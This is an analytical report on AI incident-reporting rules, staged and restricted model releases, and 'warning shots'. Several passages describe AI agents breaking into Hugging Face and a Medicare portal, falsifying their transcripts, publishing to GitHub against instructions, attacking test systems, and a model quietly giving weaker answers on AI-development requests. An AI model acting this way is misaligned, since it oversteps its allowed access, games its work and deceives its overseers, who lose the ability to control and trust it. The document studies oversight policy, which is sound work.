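Ontario gave hospitals their bypass surgery results confidentially before making them public. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 29% after the confidential reports began and did not fall further after the results became public, possibly because hospitals had already made the easiest improvements. Still, during the confidential period, hospital deaths fell faster in Ontario than elsewhere in Canada, which suggests that professionals will sometimes fix a problem just because someone has shown it to them.

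Like the surgeons, a developer whose reputation depends on a count of incidents is tempted to lower the count by running fewer dangerous tests, and then release the model anyway. Surgeons may also become less willing to try new techniques when their results are public (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*). The equivalent for an AI developer would be avoiding new kinds of safety test that might produce alarming results.

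### How pilots report their own mistakes

Since 1976, NASA, the American space agency, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in aviation report mistakes without being punished for admitting them. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a confidential report. NASA removes the names and other identifying details, warns the industry about any hazard it finds, and adds many of the reports to a public database.

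The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and punishes pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports against pilots, except where they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports a mistake within 10 days can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of it another way. This protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years, and the FAA can still put the violation on record.

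Pilots know that an air traffic controller may have noticed their mistake, and they lose almost nothing by reporting it. This is close to the lower penalty for confessing that Kaplow and Shavell recommended.

Aviation's system for reporting mistakes would be difficult for a handful of AI companies to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name usually hides who made the mistake. A report that about 700 agents had attacked a platform for sharing AI models could come from only a few developers, and removing enough detail to protect the developer might also remove the lesson. The FAA can protect pilots because it controls the penalty they fear most, but no regulator can keep a developer from losing customers. Rivals might also learn valuable methods from a detailed report.

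Confidential reporting in aviation also works alongside public investigations. An airline can't hide a crash, and a separate government board investigates it and publishes its findings. Confidential reports add information about near misses that would otherwise stay unknown. If AI developers got confidentiality without public investigations, they could keep serious failures private too.

Individual engineers would be easier to protect than companies. A neutral organisation could collect their reports of near misses, wait until it had several similar ones, and publish the technical lesson without identifying the sources.

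### What AI developers have to report

California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines for developers that sign it.

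| Rule | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has happened | Yearly reports from a new state office |
| EU code for the most powerful models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Nothing automatically |
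| EU rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Nothing automatically |

The last of these rules won't have much effect until December 2027 at the earliest, when the EU's other duties for high-risk systems start to apply.

All four rules keep the original reports from the public, at least at first. That makes reporting much less embarrassing, which should make developers more willing to do it. It also means the public must rely on the authorities to act.

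SB 53 does require large developers to publish their safety policies, along with a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Each violation, including failing to report an incident, carries a fine of up to $1 million. That is trivial for the largest developers and far below the penalties needed in the earlier worked example to make a developer admit a flaw publicly. It may still be enough to make a company report an incident confidentially if it loses little by doing so.

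### Why most of the 2026 incidents don't count

Most of the agent incidents of 2026 appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers four situations:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
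- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The first three situations don't apply to these cases, because neither the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal nor the models in Irregular's tests injured anybody. The Hugging Face attack might fit the fourth, since the agents had found ways to falsify their transcripts and OpenAI hadn't designed the test to make them do so. But under the law, the developer is the first to judge whether there is a "materially greater risk", and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

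A high threshold is defensible because developers run huge numbers of tests, and a small state office couldn't investigate every agent that tried to reach a blocked website. But injuries are a poor basis for that threshold, because whether anyone gets hurt can depend on luck. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to the British test with the invented people, which ended harmlessly only because the programmer refused the agent's malicious code. They argue that it makes more sense to judge an agent by its actions, such as acting secretly or going beyond its task, because nobody can know the outcome while it can still be prevented.

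The European code is better in this respect because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and doesn't require an injury. Deciding which breaches are "serious" would still take judgement.

### When does the clock start?

Most of these deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or decides that one has happened, so a company that doesn't search its records has nothing to report. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to look.

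On 13 October 2026 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for national security, said that his government and others had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that the governments could follow events as they happened. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it didn't commit to a deadline. The Straits Times reported that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said it was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

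"Confident" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company took at least 10 days to warn Australia after finding the break-in. A 15-day limit might have sped up the warning, and a 72-hour limit would have if OpenAI had obeyed it. Lehane had a fair point that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. A law could satisfy both by requiring a short warning within days and a fuller report later.

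OpenAI supports laws on incident reporting and would eventually like international standards, similar to those for reporting weaknesses in software. When it finds an incident in its old records, it lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if the organisation declines. Withholding the name protects victims from embarrassment but makes the account harder for others to check.

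### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would stop American states from requiring AI companies to report incidents, publish their safety plans and tests, or have independent evaluations. Wiblin, who strongly opposes the draft, wrote that it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days.

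Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but blamed its communication. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws. By Wiblin's account, the company conceded only that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate "kill switches". Wiblin does accept that the draft may keep federal powers narrow because some members of the Trump administration are hostile to Anthropic and might use broader powers to punish it.

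A single national rule could be better than several state ones, because developers would have one deadline and one definition to follow, and states might find it easier to share lessons. But a national law that removed the state duties without an equally strict replacement would make incident reporting largely voluntary. The proposal also shows that a company can be fairly open about its own failures while trying to stop governments from requiring openness.

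### Employees and outside evaluators

A developer is less likely to hide a failure if it expects an employee to reveal it. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, the federal government or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. But the danger has to involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. The law would not protect an employee who told METR or a journalist about an embarrassing near miss, which is the kind of conversation that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed say got them into trouble.

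Outside evaluators who work inside a company could help without employees having to risk their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to allow this. Following those promises, Anthropic offered METR wider access in October 2026, and OpenAI named its four evaluators in November. None of the four has yet had enough time to show whether it can find and publish something OpenAI would rather keep private.

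OpenAI chose these evaluators and agreed the limits of their work, whereas a mining company can't negotiate which tunnels an inspector sees. The agreements are most likely to improve testing, since the evaluators will point out faults that OpenAI can fix. They will increase openness only as far as the evaluators can publish without permission. A law requiring access for evaluators would make it harder for a developer to drop one after a critical report.

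### Which measures reward candour?

Audits like *Gender Shades* and mine inspections mainly reward care. The company can't hide the result, so its best response is to improve it. Neither depends on the company being honest, but an audit covers only what the auditors think to test.

Incident counts can reward silence, and so can reporting laws that apply only after somebody gets hurt. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident can have the same effect, unless the law also requires developers to monitor their agents and keep the records. Under the present rules, a developer that searches diligently for incidents takes on more duties than one that doesn't look.

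The clearest way to reward candour is to protect developers that report incidents promptly. Regulators could reduce or waive their own penalties for developers that report within days, and impose much larger ones on those that conceal an incident. This leniency shouldn't cover deliberate wrongdoing or prevent victims from suing. Investors may already reward disclosure slightly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk, although a vague warning might earn the same reward as a useful one.

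A regulator that received these reports could also publish failure rates if developers had to say how many tests they ran. A company that reported more failures because it tested more would then look less careless. The regulator would also have to ask what kinds of tests they were, because a developer could lower its failure rate by running thousands of easy ones.

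## Does the fear of embarrassment weaken the case for gradual public release?

The fear of embarrassment weakens the case for gradual public release, because that case depends on outsiders seeing a system fail. But in the main restrictions of 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity features of GPT-6 Astra, and the evidence suggests both companies were responding more to danger than to the risk of embarrassment. Outsiders still lost much of the chance to learn from a public release.

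### How OpenAI argued for gradual release

In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages because it feared people would misuse the larger versions. In a paper quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and to use findings from smaller models in decisions about larger ones. When it released the largest version, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted it couldn't know about every threat. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, liked the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review.

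OpenAI then let developers use GPT-3 and other models through its API. After about two years, OpenAI concluded that this had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. People often misused the models in ways other than those the company had feared most. This is a good argument for releasing models early, because a developer can't test for a kind of misuse it hasn't thought of.

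OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the fullest version of the argument for gradual release. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI reasoned that experts in new fields mostly predict badly, so it should release weaker systems first, watch what went wrong and improve the next ones. Meanwhile, governments and the public would have time to adapt and make rules "while the stakes are relatively low". The alternative was to build something very powerful in private and have "one shot to get it right". OpenAI added that it would change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping criminals or "accelerating an unsafe race".

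In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* went further, claiming that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It described the company's treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when OpenAI expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. The Decoder pointed out that this newer view also suited OpenAI's business. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. The 2019 documents support him, because they already describe learning from one release before making the next. If GPT-2's release was an early case of iterative deployment, a slow and limited release can be consistent with that principle.

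By July 2026 OpenAI was using the term "iterative deployment" for a model that the public couldn't use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees tried a model built to work alone for long periods. It misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and let employees use the model again. The company said this had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

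OpenAI learned something from this, but outsiders learned only what it chose to publish. Under the 2023 argument, society was supposed to learn too. OpenAI published the article on 20 July, the same day it notified Hugging Face about an attack by OpenAI's agents, so the lessons from limited internal use had not made all its testing safe.

### What the argument takes for granted

Gradual release works as promised only if people see the failures, developers report them honestly and apply the lessons, and the next model is also released publicly. Embarrassment can interfere with all of this.

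A developer that fears ridicule may give a model to fewer people, who will find fewer faults. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 conversations. It would appear about 100 times in a million public conversations, but a private trial of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A small group of testers will also ask less varied questions, and might never ask an unusual one such as how many rocks to eat.

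People can also see a failure without recognising it. The model in OpenAI's internal trial had instructions to post some results only on the company's Slack, but it found a way to publish them on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other programmers had already seen it and used the model's idea in their own work. To them it was a useful contribution, and only OpenAI knew that the model had broken its instructions.

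Honest reporting matters more as releases become more limited, but companies that fear embarrassment have a reason to report less. By California's count, OpenAI had not made public most of the cases in which it lost control of its agents.

An embarrassed developer may also learn too narrow a lesson. It may be tempted to fix the answer in the screenshot without fixing the cause, or to conclude that the mistake was letting the public try the model. Three months after Galactica, Meta released LLaMA without a demo.

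The developers with the most to lose may hold back the longest, as LeCun argued and as Google did with LaMDA. If cautious companies delay release, the public learns mostly from the failures of companies that care less about their reputations. The cautious companies' systems may fail in different ways, and regulators could be poorly prepared for them.

### Why less public release might be better

Some failures are better found in private. A public trial can reveal, with little harm, that a chatbot invents citations. But if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a public trial lets criminals use it to find them too, and developers may learn of the danger only after an attack. The argument for gradual release is strongest when the stakes are low, which was not always the case by 2026.

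Public release can also intensify competition. ChatGPT taught people a lot about chatbots, but it also alarmed Google, which declared a "code red". When OpenAI argued for gradual release in 2023, it counted an unsafe race as a reason to reconsider. If fear of embarrassment makes several developers wait a few months, they might use the time for testing or just to train a more powerful model.

The best reply is that embarrassment makes companies act on what they learn. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. Fortune (2026) reported that one paragraph revealed that the model would give weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic quickly began notifying users, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

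Anthropic had disclosed the limit itself but reversed the decision only after outsiders complained. A few business partners testing the model under a confidentiality agreement might never have complained in public. By contrast, OpenAI kept running its private agent tests for weeks after the first warnings, until the attack on Hugging Face. Fear of embarrassment can therefore make a developer less willing to release a model publicly, but more likely to fix it once it is out.

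### Mythos Preview and Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to between 40 and 50 organisations, including Microsoft and other companies whose software many people depend on, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's safety policy didn't require this decision. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't making generally available.

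OpenAI took a similar approach within weeks. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders it had vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos.

In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to release the model widely but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. Other defenders would get this access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

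### Danger or reputation?

A company that limits access will usually say it is doing so for safety. The table lists evidence that can help outsiders judge whether safety is the main reason.

| Evidence | Suggests fear of danger | Suggests fear of embarrassment |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withholds | Abilities that could do serious harm | Anything that might make a bad headline |
| Who gets access | Independent testers as well as partners | Mostly partners with reasons to stay quiet |
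| What the company publishes | Failures and successes | Mostly successes |
| What ends the restriction | Better safeguards, or time for others to repair their software | Fading publicity, or a rival's launch |
| What independent tests find | A serious danger | Little danger |

Google seems to have kept Gemini from generating pictures of people for so long mostly to protect its own reputation. The historically inaccurate pictures could mislead and offend people, but the main damage was to Google's reputation.

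Most of the evidence on Mythos Preview suggests that it is dangerous. Devin reports in *Anthropic's Most Capable Model Yet Still Cannot Verify Its Own Output* that the UK AI Security Institute found it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic also said from the start, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering anything like Mythos to everyone. About two months later it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Willison, who wasn't among the trusted partners, called the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

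The system card for Mythos Preview is also hard to explain as an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Its more than 240 pages cover reckless actions by the model, cases where it covered up wrongdoing, and problems in Anthropic's safety processes. A company mainly worried about its image could have left these out, since few outsiders could have discovered them.

Astra's restrictions match the danger more closely, because they target advanced security work and leave the rest of the model available. OpenAI had also written its definition of "Critical" in advance, though the company decided whether Astra met it. The attack on Hugging Face made another failure especially embarrassing for OpenAI, but it probably didn't cause the limits on who could use Astra's security features, since OpenAI had already imposed similar limits on its models in April and May.

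The attack did influence other safeguards. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the test that had gone wrong to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these new tests, while Astra never did. The failure clearly led to a better test. But the result is OpenAI's own, on a test it designed, and later that month the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour.

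The fear of harm and the fear of embarrassment can't be separated completely. If criminals used Mythos to shut down a hospital, the attack would harm patients and embarrass Anthropic, so either fear would justify the same restriction. Governments can also decide who gets access. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 for a time, and restored access for some American organisations only after the US government approved.

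### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger to advertise their models, since a model described as too dangerous to release sounds powerful to customers. One expert quoted in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* said that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Developers can also earn money from restricted models. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so vetted access to Astra was both a product and a safeguard.

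Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained in The Star's *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary?* (2026) of Anthropic's "very bold claims that we can't assess". Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, thought the technology wasn't too dangerous to release and that hoarding it wouldn't solve the real problem. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for risks, admitted that the company didn't know the best way to release such models.

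In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie wrote that withholding the model showed Anthropic was serious, but that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic reported that Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous best model. It also reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, in a sample of 198. But it didn't say how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them, which would make it less useful to an amateur attacker.

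The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. This could mean that Anthropic exaggerated how special Mythos was, or that the danger had already spread, in which case withholding one model would achieve less than Anthropic hoped. Neither possibility shows that Anthropic invented the danger, and the British test is evidence that it was real. Marketing is a more convincing explanation for how Anthropic presented the model than for why it withheld it.

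Outsiders could learn much of what they need without a public release. Schneier and Lie want independent audits, funded access for academic researchers, and a legal duty to publish overall performance figures, including false alarms. They also want access for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems, because 50 large organisations can't supply all the expertise that a public release would. These measures would reveal little that helps an attacker, so a developer worried only about danger would have few reasons to refuse them.

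By November 2026 Anthropic had settled on selling the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, but none for researchers who want to check the company's claims. The public can therefore still find the model's everyday faults, but it learns less about the abilities that most worry Anthropic.

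## What does this mean for warning shots?

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to reveal a larger danger while there is still time to act on it. The attack on Hugging Face partly worked as one. Governments investigated, OpenAI delayed a model and some company heads called for slower progress, but developers went on releasing more powerful models. OpenAI had seen similar failures before July, but these gave outsiders no warning because hardly anyone outside the company knew about them.

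### The hope for a small disaster

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to deal with the worst risks only after something goes badly wrong. The newsletter The Option Space explains their reasoning in a survey of past disasters. Losing control of an AI system sounds like science fiction to many politicians, and a real case might make the risk concrete enough to justify strict rules.

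Chernobyl is the most encouraging example. The Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months countries had agreed on two binding treaties, one on giving notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards. The Option Space attributes this speed largely to preparation. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, both sides in the Cold War trusted its experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties. The fallout had also crossed borders, whereas the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania harmed no other country and led to no treaty.

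The Soviet Union tried to hide the Chernobyl disaster, but workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. An AI failure in a private test may leave nothing similar for another country to detect.

People also disagree about how bad a warning shot has to be. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes a definition that requires a global catastrophe, and nothing in 2026 comes close. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) rejects hoping for warning shots altogether. Elmore refuses to wish for a disaster when her aim is to prevent one, and she thinks it is a fantasy that small disasters will win easy support for AI safety.

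*Warning shots* (2026), a post on the blog The Real AI, argues that politicians may not need a disaster to persuade them, because advanced AI threatens their own lives, as a nuclear war would. It adds that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. One reader replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens.

### Smoke under the door

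Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that any warning will be clear enough. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups of three didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

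Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting their time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that AI will never have such an alarm, because people can always explain a sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could conclude that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. His essay is about signs that human-level AI is near, but people can explain away signs of danger too.

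The best reply is that people can build an alarm. As one of his readers pointed out, people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments and developers could likewise agree in advance how to respond to particular events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes one attempt, a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers.

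OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity already works something like an alarm. When GPT-6 Astra reached it, the company limited access without waiting for everyone to agree that the model was dangerous. But a threshold like this is less reliable if the company that would have to limit access can also decide whether its model has reached it.

### Would a developer carry on regardless?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued that developers who caught a model misbehaving might carry on regardless. Managers could call the incident a fluke, and stopping would cost the company money while its rivals caught up.

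Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Around 2010, some people claimed that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that each more serious attempt will seem like old news by the time it happens.

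OpenAI's behaviour before the attack supports Shlegeris's view. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an employee as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. If California's account is right, OpenAI resumed its tests three days after the agents caused a breakdown in its own systems.

The strongest reply to Shlegeris is that, once the public knew, OpenAI paused some of its training, moved engineers to security work and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model than the GPT-6 Astra it released in September. A developer that would carry on in private may stop when customers, employees and governments know about a failure, but this doesn't help if the developer keeps the failure secret.

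Governments might also ignore a warning. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn’t change the picture much*, treats the COVID pandemic as a practice run. He had hoped it would lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, but it didn't. Only a few researchers want to do that work, but a huge industry wants to build AI, so he expects AI to be much harder to restrain.

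Readers of Soares's essay objected that governments did take strong measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they dealt with the Y2K computer bug before it could do much harm. Another reader called COVID "just one example", since a government can be good at one thing and bad at another. These objections are fair, but a government can also respond strongly to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States followed the 2001 attacks by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them.

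### Fewer failures, far fewer warnings

A failure becomes a useful warning only if someone notices it, someone discloses it, and people see it as a sign of a wider problem and act on it. In an invented example, AI developers have ten serious failures a year. Someone notices half of them, 40% of those become public, and people see half of the public ones as signs of a wider problem with AI. That makes 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 warning a year that people could act on.

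The developers then become both more careful and more secretive. Care reduces the number of failures to six, and secrecy halves the share that become public, to 20%. This leaves 6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 warnings a year, a 70% drop, compared with a 40% drop in failures.

| Developers' response | Failures | Public failures | Warnings | Chance of a year without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 2 | 1 | 35% |
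| More care | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 53% |
| More secrecy | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Both | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 74% |

(The last column assumes that one failure doesn't affect the chances of another becoming a warning.)

Outsiders can count only the public failures. These fall from 2 to 1.2 if developers become more careful and from 2 to 1 if they become more secretive. The two results are so close that outsiders couldn't tell from a year or two of news with few failures which change had happened.

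A rise in publicly reported failures can be a good sign. Suppose the developers reduce their failures from ten a year to six, don't become more secretive, and improve their monitoring so that they notice 90% of failures instead of half. The public would then hear about 2.16 failures a year, slightly more than before, even though 40% fewer were happening. There would also be 1.08 warnings a year.

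The example treats all failures alike, but a developer can't easily hide one that hurts somebody else. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before it knew who was responsible. Developers mostly conceal failures that harm nobody outside the company, which would be the best warnings to have because nobody has to suffer for them.

### Why a narrow escape can look like safety

Even when people hear about a near miss, they may learn the wrong lesson. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed mission or a near miss, in which chance helped to prevent a failure. People rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, and clearly better than the one who failed.

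Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect people's own decisions. They gave two groups data on the chance of failure and told only one of them about earlier near misses. That group chose riskier options because the danger felt smaller, even though the near misses hadn't necessarily changed the odds.

Some extra confidence after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer thinks an escaped agent causes serious damage either 10% or 50% of the time, with both figures equally likely. After one harmless escape, it should raise its confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 64%. Its overall estimate of the chance that an escape causes serious damage should then fall from 30% to 24%, which is still a substantial risk. The developer should also raise its estimate of how often agents escape.

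Experience in managing risk doesn't seem to prevent this mistake. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

The effect isn't universal. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996. The researchers found no evidence that this false alarm made residents less willing to evacuate before Hurricane Fran later that year.

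How people respond to a near miss seems to depend on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks if they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but more precautions if they see it as one that almost did. Managers can influence that interpretation. A study of NASA reported in Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) found that the organisation recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed how much a project mattered.

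Avcioglu reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", but also stressed that the agents hadn't affected its customers' data or its products, and that the test conditions were different from normal use. All of this may be true, but people who remember only the reassuring part may conclude that the existing safeguards were good enough, even though the agents could have done far more harm in a hospital or power grid.

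### What followed the July attack

Politicians reacted within days. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent testing and incident disclosure, as well as international cooperation, according to Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI*. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that week that two members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill appeared so quickly that it was probably already in preparation. *The Option Space* found that crises tend to change policy when somebody has a solution ready.

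Government inquiries were the clearest response. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The attack didn't prompt all of them, since Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

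By 30 August, 1,370 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a statement warning that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the US government to lead on worldwide rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*. In 2022, a reader of Soares's essay had cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The signatures suggest that 7% was too low, but they don't show how much the attack contributed, because the statement's concern about the speed of progress predated it.

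Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once said that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", according to *Preparing for a warning shot*. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Neither commitment required slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

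Amodei may have had other reasons for changing his position. He also wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development, which would have worried him even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face.

On 29 September Donald Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

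Companies kept launching new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the accord. OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities, and Google limited access to Argon at first. The year's warnings therefore seem to have affected how companies released powerful models more than whether they built them.

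A warning can increase demand for AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) predicts that people will often respond to an AI cyberattack by using more AI for defence. After a cyberattack by a rogue OpenAI agent, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish its full records of the attack so that independent researchers could study them. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community strengthen its defences with AI models, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*.

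Delangue's request was reasonable for the victim of an attack. Straight Arrow reported that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model because safeguards stopped the leading American models from analysing the break-in. But better defences don't make the attacking agents easier to control.

### Dangerous models or a badly isolated test?

Critics of OpenAI doubt that the attack revealed anything general about AI. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents and that they followed a logical route to an outside server. He thinks commentators who panicked had accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are.

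The details partly support him. OpenAI had told the models to look for advanced ways to break into systems, so it wanted some hacking. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the test environment wasn't truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their critical systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee said the company didn't monitor models under evaluation by default, although it carefully monitored the agents on its coding platform.

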